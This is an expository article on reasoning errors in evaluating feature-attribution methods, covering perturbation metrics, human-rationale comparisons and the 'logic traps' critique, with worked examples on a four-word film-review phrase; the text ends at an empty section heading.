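# Reasoning errors in the evaluation of feature-attribution methods

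## What attribution scores claim and how they are tested

Feature attribution explains a single numerical output of a machine-learning model, such as the probability that a review is negative, by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts, called features, might be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes several people who would act on such scores: a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error, and a creditor in the United States, who must by law tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. They all need scores that describe the model accurately. Nobody can determine the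 correct scores by inspecting a large network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates attribution with the phrase "a sometimes tedious film", which a classifier has to label positive or negative. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. (This and the other probabilities for the phrase are hypothetical.) A sensible attribution might give "tedious" a high score, "a" a score near zero, and "sometimes" a small negative score, because it softens the criticism.

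### How the main methods compute a score

Leave-one-out removes one feature and records the change in the output as that feature's score, $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus i})$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $x^{\setminus i}$ the input without feature $i$. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 without "tedious" and rises from 0.90 to 0.96 without "sometimes", the two words score 0.50 and −0.06. The scores depend on the removal operator, which is the rule for removing a feature. A researcher can delete the word, blank it out or swap in another word. Whatever goes in its place is called the replacement value.

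The gradient method, or saliency, takes the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often without its sign, instead of removing features. The derivative measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, so for text the method combines the derivatives for those numbers into one score per word. Saliency takes little compute, but it misses features whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Its value rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but its derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

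Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model these products add up to the change in output from an all-zero input, but in other models they generally do not. Like saliency, the method can miss a feature's importance where the function is flat.

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat regions by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, made up of replacement values, to the actual input:

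$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the input many papers call the baseline. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the single feature therefore receives the full 0.993.

Shapley-based scores come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature removed, restore the features one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives; the score is the average of that change over all possible orders:

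$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^\pi\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ such outputs, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample of them.

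Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, compute attention weights in normal operation. These weights determine how much the representation of one word draws on the representations of the others, and some researchers read them directly as importance scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, conclude from several earlier studies that attention weights are not in general faithful explanations, probably because the network has already mixed information from different words before it applies the weights.

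Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. If two methods disagree that much, people will naturally want a test that identifies the better one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

One explanation can be better than another by either of two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: faithfulness, or how accurately it represents what the model did, and plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their most worrying case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

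Their second example shows how even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. A hypothetical system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

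Attribution research mostly aims for faithfulness, which is hard to test because no list of true scores exists to compare against. People cannot supply one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to mark the true contributions would not need an explanation of it. For the same reason, nobody can collect correct attributions as training data.

Even full knowledge of the model does not determine a single correct set of attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients from the reference input $(0,0)$ gives each feature one half, and so does the Shapley value. From the reference input $(1,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Leave-one-out with a replacement value of 0 gives each feature 1, so the scores sum to twice the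 output. The function is fully known and every calculation is correct, but the scores differ because the calculations compare the output with what it would have been under different changes to the input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from this kind of ambiguity that, in general, attribution scores do not determine how they should be interpreted. One reader may take the scores as predictions of how the output will change under small alterations, another may take them as a ranking, and a third may keep only the top few features as a rationale, a set of features picked out as important. A rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Anyone testing faithfulness therefore has to choose which interpretation to test first.

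### Perturbation metrics

The most common tests, perturbation metrics, alter features in order of their scores and measure the change in the model's output. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the class the model predicted for the original input, $S_k$ the $k$ features with the highest scores, $x^{\setminus S}$ the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x^{S}$ the input with only those features kept.

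The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the fall in probability after removal. The name covers more than one formula. Ju and colleagues use the drop at a single cut-off, for instance the top 20% of the words, averaged over a set of examples. Shanklin and colleagues treat AOPC as an average over several cut-offs, which for one input and equal weights is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big)\Big].$$

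The four-word phrase is enough for a full calculation, using deletion as the removal operator. Attribution A ranks the words "tedious", "film", "a", "sometimes". Leave-one-out would give this order if "film" scored 0.04 and "a" 0.01. Attribution B ranks them "sometimes", "tedious", "film", "a".

| Words removed | Remaining text under A | Probability of "negative" | Drop | Remaining text under B | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
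|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sometimes tedious film | 0.90 | – | a sometimes tedious film | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | a sometimes film | 0.40 | 0.50 | a tedious film | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| 2 | a sometimes | 0.50 | 0.40 | a film | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | sometimes | 0.48 | 0.42 | a | 0.51 | 0.39 |

With $K=3$, attribution A has an AOPC of (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.42)/3 = 0.44, and attribution B has (−0.06 + 0.45 + 0.39)/3 = 0.26. Higher is better, so A is clearly better on this measure. But at the single cut-off of two words, B scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40. A reader who sees only "AOPC" in a results table cannot tell which comparison the researchers ran.

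Deletion and insertion curves plot the same kind of data. For deletion, the researcher removes features from the highest score down and plots the probability at each step; for insertion, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order. If the area under each curve is taken as its average height, the two metrics are

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} s\big(x^{S_k}\big).$$

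A good attribution should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Deletion and the averaged form of AOPC rank attributions identically when computed over the same cut-offs, because AOPC then equals the original probability minus the average height of the deletion curve.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a rationale $R$ and come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven language data sets in which people have marked the supporting evidence:

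$$\mathrm{Comp} = s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = s(x) - s\big(x^{R}\big).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the rationale should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency is good because the rationale alone should preserve it. A rationale can do well on one metric and badly on the other. In a review that calls a film both "tedious" and "dull", either word alone may be enough for a negative label. The rationale "tedious" would then do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "dull" and changes the prediction little. DeYoung and colleagues offered both metrics as a starting point and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

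Researchers still use the names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness", but not always with the original formulas. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reports sufficiency as one minus the absolute change in probability, so that higher is better, and computes comprehensiveness by masking the cited features one at a time. The system cites tens of features per patient, so removing them all together would take away most of the input. As a control, the study runs the same test on a random set of features of the same size, because a drop in the output might otherwise come from the number of missing features.

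Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change that the scores $\phi$ predict with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. Multiplying every score by ten would not change AOPC but would usually make infidelity much worse. The researcher also has to choose the distribution of $I$, and small random noise tests a different claim about the model than removing whole features does.

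### Other families of test

Tests against human annotation measure the overlap between the highest-scoring features and those people marked as evidence. Stability tests alter an input slightly without changing the prediction and check that the scores stay much the same. Randomisation tests replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, or train the model on shuffled labels, and check that the scores change. In tests with planted ground truth, researchers build a cue into the data, such as a word that always accompanies one label, confirm that the model relies on it, and check that it appears at the top of the ranking. In a variant of the perturbation metrics that needs more computation, researchers train a new model on inputs that lack the top-ranked features and measure how much accuracy drops.

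### The inference behind the tests

Different as they look, these tests share one form of reasoning. Let $F$ be the statement that the scores are faithful, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the side assumptions of the test, and $T$ the expected result:

$$F \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \;\Rightarrow\; T .$$

If $T$ does not occur, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but logic alone cannot determine whether the scores are unfaithful or a side assumption failed. If $T$ does occur, $F$ still does not follow, because something other than faithfulness may have produced the result. Inferring $F$ from $T$ is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

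Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions in the literature, usually unstated. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It allows a researcher to reject a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests depend on this assumption. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Perturbation metrics depend on this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse.

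A deletion test on the film phrase assumes that deleting "tedious" removes that word's contribution and changes nothing else. If the words also contribute independently, deleting them in the order given by a faithful ranking should make the probability fall quickly. A slow fall may mean that the ranking is wrong, but it may also mean that a second negative word compensated for the deleted one, as "dull" would in the longer review. A quick fall may mean that the ranking is right, but the probability may also have fallen because "a sometimes film" is ungrammatical and unlike anything in the model's training data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution.

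A good test result is still evidence for a method to the extent that an unfaithful method would probably have done worse, and a random control is a simple way to check this. Comparing methods requires more care, because a side assumption may fail in a way that helps only one of them. Bad results also need careful interpretation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs, which means that counterexamples to any method are easy to find and that continuing to collect them is unproductive. They ask for measures of how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, instead of a simple judgment that it is faithful or not.

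Ju and colleagues, in a paper for the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, turned these worries into a critique of the field's habits. They named three "logic traps":

1. A neural network does not decide as people do, so human explanations cannot serve as the ground truth for its attributions.
2. A perturbation metric is itself an attribution method, so it measures how closely two methods resemble each other and not how faithful either one is.
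3. When scores change between similar inputs, the model's reasoning may have changed, and the attribution method may be reporting that change correctly.

They supported each trap with an experiment and recommended that researchers stop trying to improve scores on unreliable metrics and work on reducing the traps. In the inference above, each trap is a side assumption that researchers treat as true without checking it. The third is Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, with the focus on its weakness. The proposed remedies address only this third trap, by using models that resist adversarial inputs and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Shanklin and colleagues are less dismissive of the metrics. They argue that most of the formulas express different claims that an explanation might make, and that a metric is defensible where its claim is the one the user needs.

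Researchers still support new attribution methods by counting wins over earlier ones. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) present CAGE, a method that scores the sentences of a prompt for their influence on a language model's answer. Earlier methods count only the prompt's direct effect on each generated word, while CAGE also counts influence that passes through the text the model has already generated. To test CAGE, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracked the probability of the original answer. They applied CAGE to five existing attribution methods and compared each with its unmodified version on two language models, two data sets and two deletion metrics. CAGE won all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%, and won another 40 on mathematics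 questions. Walker and Ewetz conclude from these wins that CAGE better captures the models' causal reasoning.

The consistency is evidence, but the number of wins overstates its strength, because the 40 comparisons reuse the same models, data and removal procedure and are far from independent. One of the wins is a mean of 0.184 against 0.185, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. Four of the five underlying methods also use the end-of-sequence token to compute their scores, either as the replacement for a sentence or as the reference input for Integrated Gradients. The shared token does not by itself explain the wins, because each comparison sets CAGE against the same method without CAGE, but it does tie them to one way of removing a sentence. Walker and Ewetz also ran a different kind of test, inserting irrelevant sentences into mathematics questions and checking whether the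 scores covered the original ones. CAGE won 17 of those 20 comparisons. The deletion results support the claim that CAGE finds sentences whose replacement by the end-of-sequence token lowers the probability of the answer sooner. Drawing conclusions about the model's causal reasoning requires assuming that the replacement removes what the sentence contributed and disturbs nothing else.

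## Scoring attributions against human judgement

Comparing an attribution with what people consider important requires no removal operator, because nobody alters the input. The simplest version is to look at a few heat maps and pick the method whose colours make the most sense. Ju and colleagues give an example from Murdoch and colleagues (2018), who coloured the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review according to the scores of several methods. Only their own method, contextual decomposition, marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, and they argued from this that it was better than leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. This argument holds only if the network treats the phrase the way an English speaker reads it, and the heat maps cannot show whether it does.

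Other researchers turn the comparison into numbers. SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, includes sentiment tags for individual words on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and several groups score attributions by their match with these tags. In ERASER, the overlap between the set of words $P$ that an attribution picks out and the set $H$ that people marked is the intersection over union:

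$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|P \cap H|}{|P \cup H|}.$$

DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5, and combine the precision and recall of the matches into an F1 score. They also compute F1 on single words. For methods that score every word, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked words rank above the unmarked ones. Suppose an annotator marks only "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", and an attribution picks out "tedious" and "film", in that order. The IOU is exactly 0.5, so there is no match and the passage-level F1 is 0. The word-level F1 is 0.67, and the area under the precision-recall curve is 1.

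For images, the human reference is usually a box or outline around an object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. A control that ignored the network and always pointed at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on a standard set of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, scored 68.1% on one of the classifiers. The control's score fell to 42.6% on a harder subset, where the object was small and the photograph contained at least one other category of object. Much of a high score on the full set may therefore come from photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

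### Gaps in the human reference

Human annotations also depend on the instructions. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Under the instructions, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence for neutral pairs. If a model reaches "neutral" by comparing the two sentences, its attribution should give some weight to the first, but every word the attribution highlights there counts as an error when scored against the annotations.

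Annotators also do not fully agree with one another. DeYoung and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement between 0.62 and 0.85 on the six data sets where they measured it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators had an average word-level F1 of 0.62 against the majority. Further gains are hard to interpret once an attribution method reaches that level.

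Many rationales are also incomplete, because annotators stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label. An attribution therefore loses precision if it highlights another passage that the model used. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting fuller annotations for some of the test data. The larger problem is that the annotations describe how people solve the task, which more careful annotation cannot change.

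### The premise that the model solves the task as people do

Low overlap with human rationales counts against a method only if the model relied on the evidence that people marked. Suppose that most training reviews containing the word "film" were negative and most containing "movie" were positive, and that a classifier learned to use only these two words. For "a sometimes tedious film", a faithful attribution ranks "film" first and misses "tedious", the word people marked. A method that looks up words in a dictionary of negative adjectives, without consulting the classifier, picks "tedious" and matches the human rationale exactly.

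Scoring attributions against human judgement can rank a less faithful method above a more faithful one, even if the classifier rarely uses a shortcut. If an image classifier relies on the object in 90% of photographs and on the background in the rest, a perfectly faithful method should score about 90% in the pointing game, but a method that only finds objects can score 100%. Above 90%, a higher score means that the method describes this classifier less accurately.

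In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet in one image, and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles in another. The paper classes both as failures and explains that the objects often appear together. But a network trained on such photographs may well have learned to recognise sinks by their faucets. If so, the map correctly showed what the network relied on, even though the pointing game scored it as a miss.

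Ju and colleagues tried to show that models depart from human reasoning. They trained a BERT-based language model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions with four answer options each, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced the questions with empty strings, leaving the documents and options in place. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the samples (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of the others). When the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence usually fell by less than 0.1.

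Random guessing among four options would reproduce the earlier answer about 25% of the time, so the result is well above chance. The figures also imply that the model still got at least 45% of the answers right without seeing a question. However, people can sometimes guess an answer from the document and the options too. Ju and colleagues report no human control to show how often this happens, so it is unclear how much the model's behaviour differs from people's.

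Blanking the question is also a removal test, equivalent to leave-one-out with the entire question as a single feature and an empty string as its replacement value. Ju and colleagues conclude from the small change in output that the question was not essential to the prediction, the kind of inference they criticise in their second logic trap. The document and the options were enough to produce the same answers, but the model may still have used the question when it was there. The remaining text may have compensated for its absence, as with "tedious" and "dull".

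The experiment is still more persuasive than many removal tests, because strange inputs tend to disturb a model's predictions and here most of the predictions stayed the same. The argument against human ground truth also requires only that some models use evidence people would not. Shortcuts planted on purpose can show this more directly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), for example, image classifiers learned to rely on a coloured square in the corner.

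### Whether plausible attributions tend to be faithful

Human annotations might still substitute for a faithfulness test if plausible attributions were usually faithful too. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) looked for this relationship on e-SNLI. For each example, they took the top 20% of words, ranked by attention or by gradient, and calculated their IOU with the human rationale. They also calculated a win rate, which is the share of 50 random word sets of the same size that preserved the prediction less well than the chosen words. Across three language models (GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B) and the two attribution methods, the six correlations between IOU and win rate were between −0.018 and 0.033.

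Basu and Chakraborty calculated each correlation from 351 to 493 examples, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.14 or more. Their results therefore do not rule out a weaker correlation. But even a correlation of 0.14 would be of little practical use, because one measure would explain only about 2% of the variation in the other.

They infer that plausibility benchmarks do not appear to measure faithfulness, but their data don't support so broad a conclusion. The correlations run across examples, with the model and the attribution method held fixed. These correlations show that the examples where Mistral's attention scores look most human are not noticeably the ones where those scores do best on the faithfulness test. A benchmark compares methods, and one method could score higher than another on both measures even if the measures are uncorrelated across the examples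 within each method. The measures are also coarse. An e-SNLI input averages 16 words, so the top 20% is about three words, and the overlap can take only a few values. GPT-2 is the least informative of the three models because, with the prompts used in a separate test, it got only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI labels right, about what guessing would achieve with three labels. The win rate is itself a perturbation metric, and Basu and Chakraborty found that it can depend heavily on the removal operator.

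Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat plausibility as if it were ground truth. To validate their test on cases with a known outcome, they chose four review sentences in which the gradient method picked out words like "a" and ignored adjectives like "gorgeous". They classified these attributions as unfaithful and presented the win rate of 0% as confirmation. But apart from the win rate, which they were trying to validate, the only reason to call the attributions unfaithful was that a person would not judge a film by the word "a".

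*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares eight attribution methods on the same kind of sentence-pair task as e-SNLI. It measures faithfulness by how closely the scores for an English sentence match those for its translations. This does not require removing words from the input, but it assumes that a multilingual model reasons in much the same way in each language. The methods that did best on this measure were different from those that agreed best with human highlights.

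*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) provides similar evidence from a comparison between models. Versions of the language model RoBERTa had some of the highest agreement with human rationales but often did comparatively badly on circuit retention, a measure of faithfulness based on the network's internal mechanisms. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

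Faithfulness and agreement with human rationales sometimes go together. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work by Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), who compared feature attributions with explanations that language models gave of their own answers when asked. The attributions were both more faithful and closer to human rationales. The mixed results make it unsafe to infer one property from the other, but they do not prove that the two are unrelated, because none of these researchers had the true scores and they used different stand-ins for faithfulness.

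Some evaluations combine faithfulness and plausibility into a single score. *REFER* (2023) rescales faithfulness, plausibility and task accuracy to a range from 0 to 1 and averages them. If two methods have the same accuracy, one that scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.3 for faithfulness ties with one that scores 0.3 for plausibility and 0.9 for faithfulness. A developer looking for a spurious feature would want the more faithful method.

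### What agreement with people can support

Ju and colleagues accept that the human comparison has some value. Methods that use gradients or remove features never see the human annotations. If such a method nevertheless picks "tedious" out of a long review, a natural explanation is that the network responds to that word and the method detected it. More formally, agreement $E$ is evidence for faithfulness $F$ if

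$$P(E \mid F) > P(E \mid \neg F).$$

The left side is large if the model probably uses the same evidence as people, for example because researchers have checked that it still performs well without the obvious shortcuts. The right side is small if an unfaithful method would rarely hit the marked features. Ju and colleagues are right that disagreement cannot refute a method, but the same inequality implies that if agreement is evidence for a method, disagreement is evidence against it, though it may be weak.

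In the pointing game, always choosing the centre of the image can score well without using the model. A random point is too weak a control, because a method can beat it by finding the middle of the photograph. Better controls use the input but ignore the model, such as the centre of the image or a dictionary of sentiment words. If a method only matches such a control, the result is no evidence that its attributions describe the model.

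Agreement with human annotations is also less informative when those annotations have influenced training. Dembinsky and colleagues added training objectives that pushed classifiers' attributions towards the outline of the object. The average share of attribution inside the outline rose by up to 14 percentage points, but average accuracy on images where a shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. The objectives improved the maps more consistently than they changed the evidence that the classifiers used.

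### Human preference as a test of metrics

People can also judge the metrics that researchers use to rank attribution methods. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, propose a metric for image classifiers that avoids the unnatural images produced by deleting or blurring pixels. They take the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of an image's patches and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint them as the class the classifier ranked second. If the prediction switches to that class, the metric credits the attribution method by an amount that depends on a comparison between the method's maps for the original and repainted images.

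Cohen and colleagues ran a user study to compare this metric with deletion, blurring and replacement by the mean colour. For each of these older metrics, they sampled 10 images on which it and the new metric favoured different attribution methods. Participants saw two maps and chose the one that better fitted the image and the predicted class. In 656 responses, the 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new metric favoured. Cohen and colleagues conclude that this demonstrates "improved faithfulness and plausibility".

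The study supports the claim about plausibility, which Cohen and colleagues present as a goal in its own right. For faithfulness, it repeats the error of relying on human judgement, this time to score the metrics instead of the maps. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A good faithfulness metric should give a higher score to a map that highlights the water, but participants who know only the photograph, the label and the two maps will probably choose the one that highlights the boat. Their votes then count against the better metric. Cohen and colleagues also report high agreement among the participants (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79), which shows that people share a view of what a good map looks like, but not that such a map reflects how the classifier works.

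The metric and the participants may also agree because both favour compact maps. Stable Diffusion has difficulty repainting scattered single pixels, so Cohen and colleagues group pixels into patches. Even with patches, a map concentrated on one object probably makes the repainting easier, and people are likely to find it more convincing. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and often produces scattered maps. On the three convolutional networks in the study, the older metrics ranked it first, while the new metric ranked GradCAM or FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had won because its scattered maps led to unnatural images under the older metrics. That may be true, but the generator's difficulty with scattered regions could equally explain why SmoothGrad lost under the new one.

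They have better evidence for faithfulness from an experiment without human judges. For each metric, they rescaled the scores and measured the distance between the attribution methods' average score and the score of a random map. On VGG, a convolutional network, the distance was 0.55 for the new metric and 0.42 for blurring, the best of the older metrics. On AlexNet, also convolutional, it was 0.69 for the new metric and 0.32 for deletion. On a vision transformer, blurring was slightly ahead, with 0.59 to 0.57. A metric that gives attribution methods and random maps similar scores is of little use, so these results favour the new metric on the convolutional networks. However, random maps are also scattered, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from compactness.

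## Perturbation tests that share a method's own definition of importance

Perturbation metrics need no human reference, but they remove features and record the resulting change, and many attribution methods compute their scores in much the same way. If a method and a metric use the same removal operator, computing the method's scores already carries out part of the test, and a good result may show little more than this overlap. This is the second logic trap that Ju and colleagues describe.

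### Deleting a single word

The overlap is complete when AOPC uses deletion and a cut-off of one word. Let $t$ be the word that the tested attribution ranks first. For one input,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_1 = s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus t}\big) = \phi_t^{\mathrm{LOO}},$$

where $\phi_t^{\mathrm{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out score of that word. Leave-one-out ranks first the word with the highest such score, so no other method can beat it. In "a sometimes tedious film", any attribution that puts "tedious" first ties with leave-one-out at 0.50, and any attribution that puts "sometimes" first gets −0.06. At this cut-off, the metric only measures agreement with leave-one-out, as Ju and colleagues argue.

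A method can score worse on this test because it describes the model correctly. If the classifier responds to both "tedious" and "dull" in the longer review, an attribution that correctly ranks these two words first gets an AOPC near zero, because the remaining word compensates for the deleted one. An attribution that ranks a neutral word first can score higher if deleting that word happens to make the sentence awkward.

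In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that leave-one-out "solves" two metrics from the literature, meaning that no other attribution scores higher on them for a given input. The first metric records whether deleting the top-ranked word flips the predicted label, and the proof for it assumes two labels, as in their experiments. The second is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the changes in output when each word is deleted alone. On a sentiment classifier, leave-one-out had a rank correlation of 1.000, and the runner-up had 0.527. Leave-one-out's correlation was perfect by definition, because its scores are the changes in output that the metric compares them with.

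### An experiment with three winners

Ju and colleagues checked whether this kind of advantage appears in ordinary comparisons, which alter more than one word. They trained BERT to label SST-2 sentences as positive or negative, reaching 86.4% accuracy, and compared leave-one-out with two newer methods, Marg and HEDGE. Marg replaces a word instead of deleting it. A language model estimates how likely each possible substitute is, and Marg averages the classifier's output over the substitutes, weighted by likelihood. HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller spans at the points where the words interact least. To score a span, it replaces all the other words with a padding token, used as filler, and measures how far the prediction is from the boundary between the two classes.

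The papers that introduced Marg and HEDGE had used different metrics. The Marg paper replaced the top-ranked words with words sampled from BERT's predictions and measured the area under the probability curve. The HEDGE paper deleted the top-ranked words and computed AOPC. Ju and colleagues ran both metrics, then swapped their removal operators to produce two more. They also designed two metrics to suit HEDGE, in which they padded the least important words. If the attribution is good, padding these words should barely change the prediction, so higher values are better for these two metrics. All six metrics altered 20% of the words.

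| Metric | Words altered | Better | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion | most important | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Area under curve, deletion | most important | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, replacement | most important | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Area under curve, replacement | most important | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
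| AOPC, padding | least important | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Area under curve, padding | least important | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method ranked first on the two metrics that most resembled it. HEDGE ranked last on the metric from its own paper but first when the test used padding. A researcher could therefore have made any of the three methods rank first by choosing the metric.

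The experiment covers one model and one data set, and some of the gaps are small. Marg's lead over leave-one-out on AOPC with replacement is 0.013, which might disappear with a different sample of sentences. The padding results are also hard to interpret, because Ju and colleagues switched both from deletion or replacement to padding and from altering the most important words to altering the least important. HEDGE scores a span by keeping it and padding the rest, so either change could have helped it. Padding the most important words, or deleting the least important ones, would separate the two explanations, but none of the six metrics does this.

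Sentence length explains part of leave-one-out's success. Ju and colleagues deleted 20% of the words in each sentence, rounded down, with a minimum of one. They therefore deleted exactly one word from any sentence of fewer than ten words, and on those sentences leave-one-out was certain to get the best possible AOPC. Zhou and Shah's version of the same review sentences averages 19 words, and a sentence of that length would lose three words under the same rule. With three deletions, sharing the removal operator no longer guarantees the best possible AOPC.

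### Removing several words at once

Leave-one-out scores each word while all the others are present. Most perturbation metrics delete one word after another, and the effect of deleting the second depends on whether the first is still there. In the film phrase, attribution A ranks the words in the same order as leave-one-out, but attribution B scores better at a cut-off of two words.

Zhou and Shah's experiments on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier show the same thing on a larger scale. They measured comprehensiveness by deleting words and averaging the drop in output over every cut-off from no words to all of them. LIME scored 0.682, a Shapley-based method 0.612, Integrated Gradients 0.525, leave-one-out 0.509, plain gradients 0.327 and a random ranking 0.218. Leave-one-out came fourth of the five attribution methods even though it deletes words just as the metric does. Ju and colleagues' rule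 is that a method does better the more it resembles the metric, so resemblance must involve more than sharing a removal operator.

LIME fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, so its scores reflect how a word matters when other words are missing too. This makes it more similar to a metric that removes many words in turn. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, repeat the criticism by Ju and colleagues and report that the creators of the M4 benchmark acknowledged this similarity. The benchmark's results for LIME may therefore be skewed. But LIME's success could also be described as a real merit, because LIME predicts the effect of removing several words better than leave-one-out does. The metric cannot distinguish between these descriptions, because it measures only how well a method predicts the effect of deletions.

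A researcher can also skip attribution methods and search directly for the word ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search, looking for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Beam search builds the ranking one word at a time. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 partial rankings that score best, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked them all. The resulting rankings scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and 0.020 on sufficiency, where lower is better, compared with 0.033 for LIME. The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation and LIME took 4.75. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step cut the time to 0.38 seconds and still gave a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

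### Two best rankings for one linear model

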